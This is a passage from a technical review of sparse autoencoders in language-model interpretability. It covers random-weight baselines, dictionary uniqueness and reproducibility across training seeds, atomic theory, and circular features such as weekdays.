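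The name "nonlinear" can mislead, because plain noise would also end up in this part. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is the sum of a signal with variance 3 and independent noise with variance 1, and the SAE reconstructs the signal exactly. The error is then the noise, and the best linear prediction from the coordinate explains only a quarter of its variance, so the rest counts as nonlinear. Dense noise and features that need more than one dimension are both candidates for the constant remainder.

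The remainder affects the model, whatever it contains. When Engels and colleagues inserted SAE reconstructions into the network, both parts of the error worsened its predictions in proportion to their size. Gurnee had found in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* that such reconstructions disturb the output more than random changes of the same size do. Engels and colleagues report that this effect disappeared in follow-up work with a better control, in which the change pointed along the difference between two real activations. A network reacts more strongly to changes in directions its activations normally vary in, so Gurnee's result doesn't show that SAEs lose something especially important.

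### Latents that are nearly always on

An average k also doesn't show how unevenly the latents fire. With k = 160 and 73,728 latents, the average latent is active on 0.2% of tokens, but some are active on a large share of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) found that these dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite atoms, and linked some of them to a token's position in the text or its part of speech. When they removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained new SAEs on what was left, dense latents mostly did not reappear.

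We would expect opposite pairs if part of the activation is dense. An SAE with non-negative weights needs two atoms to represent a quantity that is sometimes above and sometimes below its average, and one of the two is on for almost every token. Each pair adds only about 1 to k, so an SAE can represent a few dozen dense quantities within its sparsity limit. The activations would then be the sum of a sparse part and a small dense part, and we could not tell this apart from a fully sparse code using k alone.

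### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true atoms of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built each vector as a sum of about 20 of them with positive coefficients, and gave every SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct k.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly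 all of them among the most frequent.

These results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right atoms, but 67% was not good reconstruction. By the method used earlier for 20 random atoms in 512 dimensions, the 20 best of 3,200 random atoms capture roughly two thirds of an arbitrary vector in 100 dimensions, so the three SAEs did about as well as chance. The test is also hard, because 20 active features are 20% of the dimensions, against 7% for the SAEs on Gemma. By the formula for large dictionaries given earlier, basis pursuit would start to fail at about 14 active features, even if it were given the true atoms. The success of TopK shows that the atoms were still recoverable, at least when all were equally common.

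For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each with some part of the SAE held at or near random values:

- In the Frozen Decoder, every atom is a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder and the constants.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the atoms start at random and may move, but after each step the training procedure pulls them back to within a cosine of 0.8 of where they started.
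- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder vectors are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the atoms.

The second baseline came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its atoms had barely changed direction.

The comparison used four measures: explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. For interpretability, a language model described each of 200 latents from the texts that activate it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. Guessing would be right half the time. For probing, the researchers picked the single latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on it. For editing, they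 replaced parts of the code for "Paris" with the code for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language its people speak. The editing score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language.

The headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with k = 160, are:

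| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave everything else alone but never move Paris. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect. In layer 19, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so equal scores there mean little. Across all the models, layers and SAE types they compared, Korznikov and colleagues found the trained SAEs significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word,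 although the gaps are much smaller than one would hope if the measures detected real features.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which comes closest, is also less random than its name suggests. Its constraint allows an atom 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is the atom's random starting direction and v is a perpendicular direction learned from the data. This atom has a cosine of 0.6 with v, while a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.02 with it. Even with a limit of 0.95, the cosine with v can reach 0.31. At that limit, the scores fell to 0.69 for explained variance, 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the atoms cannot represent such features, but an atom can be useful without being that close.

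A latent's interpretability depends on which inputs activate it, and so on the encoder. The baselines that score well on interpretability still train the encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues themselves give a simpler explanation for the probing result, which is that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

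### What the controls mean for sparsity

For the sparsity claim, the explained variance column matters most, and it shows the largest gaps. At k = 160, the fully trained SAE explains 85% of the variance and the Frozen Decoder 57%. The Frozen Decoder's score is this high partly because its atoms were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations. With atoms drawn evenly from all directions, it explained 43%.

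That lower figure is about what we would expect from geometry alone. If we take the 160 random atoms closest to an arbitrary vector, out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, and fit their weights, they capture a little over 40% of its squared length. The same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives about 31%, and Korznikov and colleagues measured 27%. So 43 points of the trained SAE's 85% require no structure in the activations. Another 14 points come from knowing the axes along which the activations vary, and the remaining 28 come from learning the atoms.

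Sparsity may not account for all 28, because a dictionary optimized for a dense Gaussian cloud would also beat random draws from that cloud, as the pairs of opposite atoms did above. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of optimization, one would have to train an SAE on Gaussian surrogate data with the same covariance as the original data. The frozen baselines don't do this, since they restrict the dictionary and leave the data unchanged.

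Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Two other studies support the criticism. In one of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests that produces the probing and editing scores. He checked how much each score varies across repeated measurements of the same SAE, whether it tracks the truth on synthetic data, and whether it distinguishes early from late stages of training. Two measures other than probing and editing failed badly enough that he advises against using them, and the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed. If the tests are this imprecise, a small gap between trained and random SAEs may be due more to the tests than to the SAEs.

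*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse codes and low coherence make an SAE's latents understandable in vision models. The researchers trained SAEs on embeddings of image patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, and had a captioning model describe each patch. A language model then used five images that strongly activated a latent to infer what the latent responds to. The same model, or a second one, used that explanation to predict the latent's activation on each patch of ten further images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the researchers checked it in a study with human participants.

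This score did not correlate with reconstruction quality, the number of active latents or the coherence of the dictionary, and these measures did not correlate with one another either. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that an overcomplete dictionary, low coherence and a small k are "at most necessary but not sufficient" for atoms that people can understand. Low coherence may not even be necessary, since Garg and colleagues constructed features that remain readable although their atoms have cosines of about 0.9.

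### Networks with random weights

The baselines so far randomize the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the residual streams of Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared several versions:

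- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept;
- a control with the trained weights, in which each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred.

The control removes the connection between a token and its vector, so the network receives meaningless input. As expected, descriptions of the control's latents predicted their activations no better than chance. SAEs on the untrained and randomized models, however, had interpretability and explained variance scores similar to those of SAEs on the trained model. The scores were closest in the larger models.

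The latents themselves differed between the random and trained networks. Many of those from the random networks responded to a single token wherever it occurred, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". In the trained model, one latent responded to various phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but stayed lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way.

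Single-token latents are easy to explain, because a phrase like "fires on the word *papers*" describes one perfectly. They are also easy to learn. A token's representation before the first layer of a transformer is its embedding, so a dictionary with one atom per token describes it exactly with k = 1. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Heap and colleagues used 64 atoms per dimension, or about 262,000 atoms for the largest model and 33,000 for the smallest. Only the large dictionaries have enough atoms for every token, which may be one reason the random models scored worse at small sizes.

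Random layers can preserve this structure. If f = Az and a layer multiplies f by a matrix W, then Wf = (WA)z, so the code z stays the same and only the atoms change. Non-linear steps such as ReLU can even add sparsity, as noted earlier. Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data through a small random network with one ReLU layer, and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. On the inputs, data built from sparse features allowed much sparser codes than Gaussian data at the same explained variance. On the outputs, the gap was much smaller and both kinds of data allowed fairly sparse codes, so the random network had made even dense Gaussian noise look sparser.

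### Does the sparsity belong to the data or to the network?

If an untrained network yields sparse codes with understandable latents, then finding such codes in a trained network doesn't show that training produced them. Text is already sparse, because any one passage uses very few of the words in the language and touches on very few of the topics people write about. An SAE may therefore recover structure in the text that the network merely passes along, and we may learn little from it about what the network computes.

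This result undermines two common inferences, that sparse codes are a product of learning and that the atoms are the variables with which the network computes. Supporting either inference requires showing something in the trained network that the random one lacks. The result does not count against the sparsity claim itself, which describes the vectors without specifying where their structure came from. If the representations of an untrained network are sums of a few token directions, the claim is true of that network.

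There is some evidence of this kind. The rising entropy in Heap and colleagues' data is one example, and they state that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. They also cite two earlier comparisons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted the state of a chess game much better from trained networks than from random ones. Chess is a useful case because the facts that matter, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not correspond to single tokens in the list of moves, so a random network that passes tokens along would not represent them.

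A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* considers Heap and colleagues' results valid but attributes them partly to the scoring method. This is plausible, since averaging scores over latents weights a single-token latent as heavily as an abstract one. But the scoring method explains only the interpretability scores. Explained variance at k = 32, which does not depend on any description of the latents, was also similar for trained and random networks, so by that measure training did not make the representations noticeably sparser.

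Training the SAE more than once reveals a further difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the random-weight experiment on GPT-2 and again found high interpretability scores, but the latents learned from the random network did not recur when SAE training started from a different random seed.

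## Whether learned dictionaries agree on the same atoms

Retraining an SAE on the same trained network with a new seed recovers only some of the same latents. The extent of this overlap is evidence about the sparsity claim. If representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atoms, then under suitable conditions only one dictionary fits them, and every successful run should find the same atoms. A dense Gaussian cloud has no preferred axes, so different runs could find different atoms that reconstruct it equally well.

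### When a dictionary is unique

The uniqueness results given earlier concern the code of a vector on a known dictionary. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2015), in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*, showed when the dictionary is unique as well. They make four assumptions:

1. Every vector in the data has an exact code with at most K non-zero weights.
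2. No two different codes with at most K non-zero weights give the same vector.
3. The data contain enough different mixtures of every group of K atoms.
4. The rival dictionary has the same number of atoms and also gives every vector an exact code with at most K non-zero weights.

The rival dictionary must then consist of the same atoms, apart from their order and scaling.

Peng and colleagues give a short proof of a close variant, shown here for K = 2 in a space of at least four dimensions. The vectors that mix tennis and money fill a plane. In the rival dictionary, each of these vectors must lie in a plane spanned by two of its atoms. Any plane other than the tennis–money plane meets it in at most a line, and finitely many lines cannot cover a rich set of mixtures, so one of the rival planes must be the tennis–money plane. By the same argument, another must be the tennis–France plane. These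 two planes share only the tennis line, so the rival atom common to both pairs must lie along it.

Real data violate some of these assumptions. SAEs leave a tenth or more of the variance unexplained, so the codes are not exact. With 15,000 atoms and K = 20 there are about 10⁶⁵ groups of atoms, far more than any corpus could contain. Some groups cannot occur at all. If every text about Wimbledon is also about tennis, the Wimbledon atom w never appears without the tennis atom t, and for any positive λ

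z_t t + z_w w = (z_t + λz_w) t + z_w (w − λt).

Replacing w with w − λt, rescaled to length 1, therefore gives a dictionary that fits just as well, with an equally sparse non-negative code. Each atom activates on the same texts in both dictionaries, but the replaced atom points in a different direction.

### Different seeds, different atoms

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the atoms and once for the encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least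 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Both figures are far above chance, since a random atom's best match among 32,768 others in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15. But they are far below what one would expect from the uniqueness theorem.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a run still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. But the latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and larger k, and higher after longer training.

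*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more agreement for 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The dictionaries were smaller, and the criterion was looser because only the atoms had to match, not the encoder vectors. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

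The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
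| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible atoms. Part of the trend may come from shorter training rather than from the data. Ghosh and colleagues state that they fixed the number of training steps and used each activation only once, but these statements are hard to reconcile if the batch size is constant.

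The comparison may also overstate agreement, because both SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matching latents have the same position in both SAEs, such as number 2782 in each, which would be very unlikely otherwise. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier study that matched latents between layers of Gemma 2, having learned that every SAE in the collection it used started from the same seed.

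### Features that split, and the wrong k

Dictionaries of different sizes disagree more systematically. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and other base64 content in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no size is the right one. When they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others could only replace latents it already had. They also trained an SAE on the atoms of another SAE, and it decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If atoms can be decomposed in this way, they are not the basic units that the sum claim needs.

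However, splitting can arise even when the true atoms are clear. Suppose "sport" is (1, 0), "tennis" is (0, 1), and tennis never appears without sport. Tennis texts are then (1, 1), and other sports texts are (1, 0). With the true atoms, (1, 1) has a total weight of 2. With a combined atom, (1, 1)/√2, it has a weight of 1.41 and the reconstruction is still exact. An L1 penalty therefore favours a dictionary with one atom for tennis texts and another for other sports texts, so no atom is active on all sports texts.

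*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary under the L1 objective, no latent is active only when another is active. A broad feature and a special case of it therefore cannot each have their own latent. The proof does not depend on how the network produced the data, so feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

A wrong k has a similar effect. With k = 1, a TopK SAE using the true atoms cannot reconstruct (1, 1), whereas the split dictionary reconstructs both sports vectors exactly. With k = 2 both dictionaries are exact, so reconstruction error favors neither. In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs mix correlated features when k is too small, and also mix features when it is too large. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too small a k. On this view, the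 correct k depends on the representations themselves, so researchers can't choose it just for convenience.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs vary in all these ways but argue that a fixed set of atoms could still underlie them. They start from the postulate described earlier, in which the dictionary has M atoms and at most K of them are active for any input.

Their first theorem extends uniqueness to dictionaries of other sizes. If the data contain sufficiently varied mixtures of every group of K atoms, no exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K atoms per input. An exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms in total must use at least 2K of them for some inputs. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and replaces the words "sidewalk" and "tree" with "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs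 a second new word, "nosidewalk", so the vocabulary is no smaller and some descriptions are longer.

The factor of two comes from an argument about matchings. Suppose the rival dictionary can represent any mixture of K true atoms with at most 2K − 1 of its own. Then all mixtures of a given group of K true atoms lie in the span of a single set of at most 2K − 1 rival atoms. Representing any group of up to 2K true atoms takes at least as many rival atoms, because the true atoms in the group are linearly independent. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that each true atom can be assigned a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least M atoms.

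A much stronger result holds for almost every choice of true atoms. If a dictionary has M′ atoms instead of M in d dimensions, some inputs need at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M atoms. In 3,072 dimensions, if the dictionary had a tenth fewer atoms, some inputs would need more than 300.

Both results concern exact dictionaries, whereas any SAE is probably too small and only approximate. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m atoms with nearly the lowest possible error, trained with the correct K, recovers every atom for which

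pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where the constant C depends on neither m nor M. The theorem also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold. A third theorem covers hierarchies and guarantees, for sufficiently common families, one latent that is active whenever the parent is and one for each child.

Three predictions follow. Many atoms in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Large enough SAEs should have latents for both broad features and their special cases, even if the broad ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

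The guarantee is numerically weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as √m. For m = 4,096, that is 64 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, but the theorem doesn't establish whether 10% or 90% of the atoms should persist.

### Testing the three predictions

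Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and k increased from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. Two atoms could match if their cosine was at least 0.7, regardless of their encoder vectors. An atom counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

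| Atoms | Matched with a new seed at the same size (Gemini) | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The headline result that about 70% of atoms persist is for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, the most favourable of these three sizes. The seed column shows that with 512 atoms, two runs of the same size nearly agree, so most of the loss comes from increasing the size. This fits the theory if small SAEs learn what Peng and colleagues call molecules, which are mixtures of correlated atoms. With 32,768 atoms, changing only the seed loses almost half of the atoms, and increasing the size loses only slightly more.

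To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of collections. PCA axes mostly did not match at all, and at most 15% of them did in any pair. This is good evidence that the agreement does not come just from the main axes of variation. But only two of the ten pairs had no training data in common, because four of the collections came from splitting the same text in two different ways and the fifth contained all of it. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because its axes depend on the variances in each collection. Centroids from k-means clustering would be a harder baseline, because two collections that both contain text about food could each have a food cluster whether or not the embeddings are sparse sums.

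For the third, they looked for latents that identify first letters and two-letter beginnings of words, the countries and continents of cities, and groups of living things. Average performance at every level was best in the two largest SAEs. For example, with 512 atoms, one latent was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the most similar latent was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", while separate latents covered these groups. With 131,072, a latent for "a" was again active on more than 90% of each group, alongside latents for "ab" and "ap".

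The return of the broad latent is the most surprising prediction, but its cause is uncertain because k rose along with dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared. They suggest that splitting may happen mainly because k is too small, which is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work.

The same change lowered persistence in Gemini, from 73% to 59% with 4,096 atoms and from 59% to 43% with 512. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the correct K is a property of the representations and does not depend on the size of the SAE. Small SAEs may still do better with a smaller k in practice, and Peng and colleagues saw a somewhat similar pattern in simulations. But until someone can determine K independently, a poor result at one k can always be attributed to choosing the wrong k.

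### What the unmatched atoms could be

The atomic theory can explain atoms without a match by supposing that every dictionary includes the most common atoms and each run fills its remaining places with a different selection of rare ones. The data support part of this explanation. In Gemini SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a persistent atom was active more often than a non-persistent one in about 80% of comparisons. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found the same tendency in GPT-2, where latents that recurred in almost every run were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for those that recurred in almost none.

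This explanation can fit almost any amount of disagreement. Suppose each run has room for 1,000 rare atoms, and each rare atom has a 1% chance of being included. The full list must then contain 100,000 rare atoms. If the atoms recur less often, one can assume a longer list. To test the explanation, one would need to show that the list ends, for example by pooling atoms from many runs until new runs stop adding any. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of this in their nine runs. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly with more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero.

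A rival explanation is that runs agree on a subspace but choose different axes within it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports this by comparing the atoms directly. The unstable atoms do not recur individually, but the subspace they occupy does, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable atoms in one run works almost equally well in another. In a synthetic experiment with true features in a low-dimensional subspace, the SAE recovered the subspace but not the individual features. The axes could be arbitrary because the data in the subspace are dense, but also because the features are sparse and the SAE cannot separate them.

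The unstable atoms still occupy around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even with four times as many unstable latents removed to compensate for their lower activity.

A theory without atoms could also predict much of the agreement. If texts simply form clusters of different sizes, large clusters would attract an atom in every run, whatever the seed, dictionary size or mix of data, while small clusters would do so only sometimes. This theory reproduces the first two predictions and the link with frequency. It does less well on the third, because clusters should become finer as their number grows. Peng and colleagues found this when they ran k-means on the same embeddings, but the large SAEs kept about as many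 broad features as the small ones and added narrow ones. This difference is partly due to the methods themselves, because k-means assigns each text to one cluster, whereas an SAE with k = 128 can use broad and narrow atoms together. A fairer comparison would use clusters that can overlap.

### When the method fails and the hypothesis holds

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on a sample of the data converge on the same latents as SAEs trained on all of it. The conditions include two strong assumptions, that only one set of latents minimizes the training objective and that training reaches this minimum. If either assumption fails, training runs can disagree even if the representations are sparse sums of fixed atoms.

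Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that both can fail. When there are more latents than true features, some dictionaries reach zero error without recovering any feature. The pairs of opposite atoms described earlier are a simple example, since they work along arbitrarily rotated axes. The analysis leaves sparsity to the activation function, so adding an L1 penalty or using a small k would rule out some of these solutions, though the sports example shows that it would not rule out all the wrong ones.

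Training can also stop at a spurious minimum, a dictionary with more error than necessary that small adjustments do not improve. Take two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. Suppose one latent responds to both and returns (½, ½) each time, while a second latent is dead, meaning it is never active. The squared error is ½ for each feature. No adjustment to the first latent alone can reduce the total, and the dead latent receives no training signal. Tang and colleagues prove that minima with such mixed latents are common, although their proof covers changes to the encoder or the atoms, but not both at once. Restarting dead latents during training lowered the final error of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, as expected if training had been stuck at a spurious minimum.

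They then tested the methods on synthetic data for which the hypothesis is true by construction, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about ten active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and ReLU SAEs recovered none. This measure is somewhat harsh because it compares encoder vectors with the true directions, and a good encoder vector need not equal its atom. But the ReLU SAEs' average best cosine was 0.21, close to what random vectors would give. As in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, a method can therefore miss nearly all the atoms even when they exist.

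*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers a way to look for such failures in real activations. It pooled latents from many runs and used those most likely to recur to initialize a new SAE of the usual size. After brief training, this SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable latents. Ordinary training thus leaves out reproducible atoms that would have worked about as well, which suggests that the training method is a source of instability. But further training made some of the stable latents less reproducible, so the objective itself seems to favor some directions that vary from run to run.

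Runs can also agree on the wrong atoms. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs did far worse on Tang and colleagues' synthetic data. By Dorrell's theorem, the L1 penalty pushes every run towards the same kind of splitting, and in the limit of a very wide dictionary each ray of data gets its own atom. Such runs may therefore agree because they share the penalty.

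## Features that fill a curve or a plane

Training runs may also produce different atoms because some features are not made up of atoms. If a network places the values of a feature around a circle, many sets of atoms describe that circle equally well, so each run can end with a different set.

### A feature that cannot be split

Two coordinates do not make a two-dimensional feature, because they may just be two one-dimensional features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that separates the cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it in one of two ways:

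- It is separable if the two parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- It is a mixture if a share of its values lies in fewer dimensions than the rest. Their example is the breed of a dog, with one axis per breed and only one breed present at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it. Points spread evenly around a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), are an example. Their coordinates are not independent, because the first determines the second up to its sign, and this remains true after any rotation because the circle is unchanged. The feature isn't a mixture either, because a line meets a circle in at most two points and so contains a negligible share of the data.

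Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead. The first is the mutual information between the coordinates, measured at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

### Twelve atoms on a circle

Suppose a dictionary has 12 atoms spaced every 30° around the circle. The point at 10° lies between the atoms at 0° and 30°, and

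(cos 10°, sin 10°) ≈ 0.68·(1, 0) + 0.35·(cos 30°, sin 30°).

A point φ degrees past one atom has weight sin(30° − φ)/sin 30° on that atom and sin φ/sin 30° on the next. Neither weight is negative, so every point has an exact code with at most two of the 12 weights above zero. Using only one atom per point still explains about 98% of the variance.

This code is sparse and exact, but the feature is the angle, not any individual atom. One atom sits at 30°, but that angle is no more special than 29°. Rotating all 12 atoms by 10° gives a different dictionary that works just as well, and evenly spaced dictionaries of three or 100 atoms would also need at most two weights per point. We therefore can't conclude that a dictionary's atoms are the network's units just because the dictionary is sparse.

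Two non-zero weights for a circle are few in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where the circle would normally be one feature among thousands, though they are not few in a plane. If ten such circles were active at once, the code would have about 20 non-zero weights, as many as the longer SpLiCE codes.

Training also favours more atoms than are needed to represent the plane. With four atoms at right angles, the total weight of a code can reach 1.41, but with 12 it never exceeds 1.04, so an L1 penalty favours 12. Twelve atoms would also work better in a TopK SAE that could activate only one of them at a time, because four would explain only 82% of the variance.

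### The days of the week

An SAE with spare atoms should thus place them all around a circle, and neighbouring atoms should have high cosines (0.87 when they are 30° apart). To search for circles, Engels and colleagues grouped the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the main axes of variation. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. All three groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores, but one fell to 105th when the researchers combined the scores differently.

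They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 despite its circles, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

The researchers intervened by fitting a linear map from the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle, moving that point to another day's position, and replacing the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a question about the other day. The circle from the SAE's atoms worked nearly as well in the layer where they found it. Two layers earlier, the SAE circle still worked, but the circle fitted to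 the original layer had no effect.

The calculation therefore takes the day from the circle, but the model does not necessarily add by rotating around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work in which a Llama model handled cyclic concepts by base-10 addition instead.

The points between Monday and Tuesday may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the weekday activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along the curve roughly matched distances between the model's output distributions, which suggests a continuous scale.

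Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states instead. When they moved an early-layer activation of the same model along the curve, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. It changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction for early and late, outside the plane of the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

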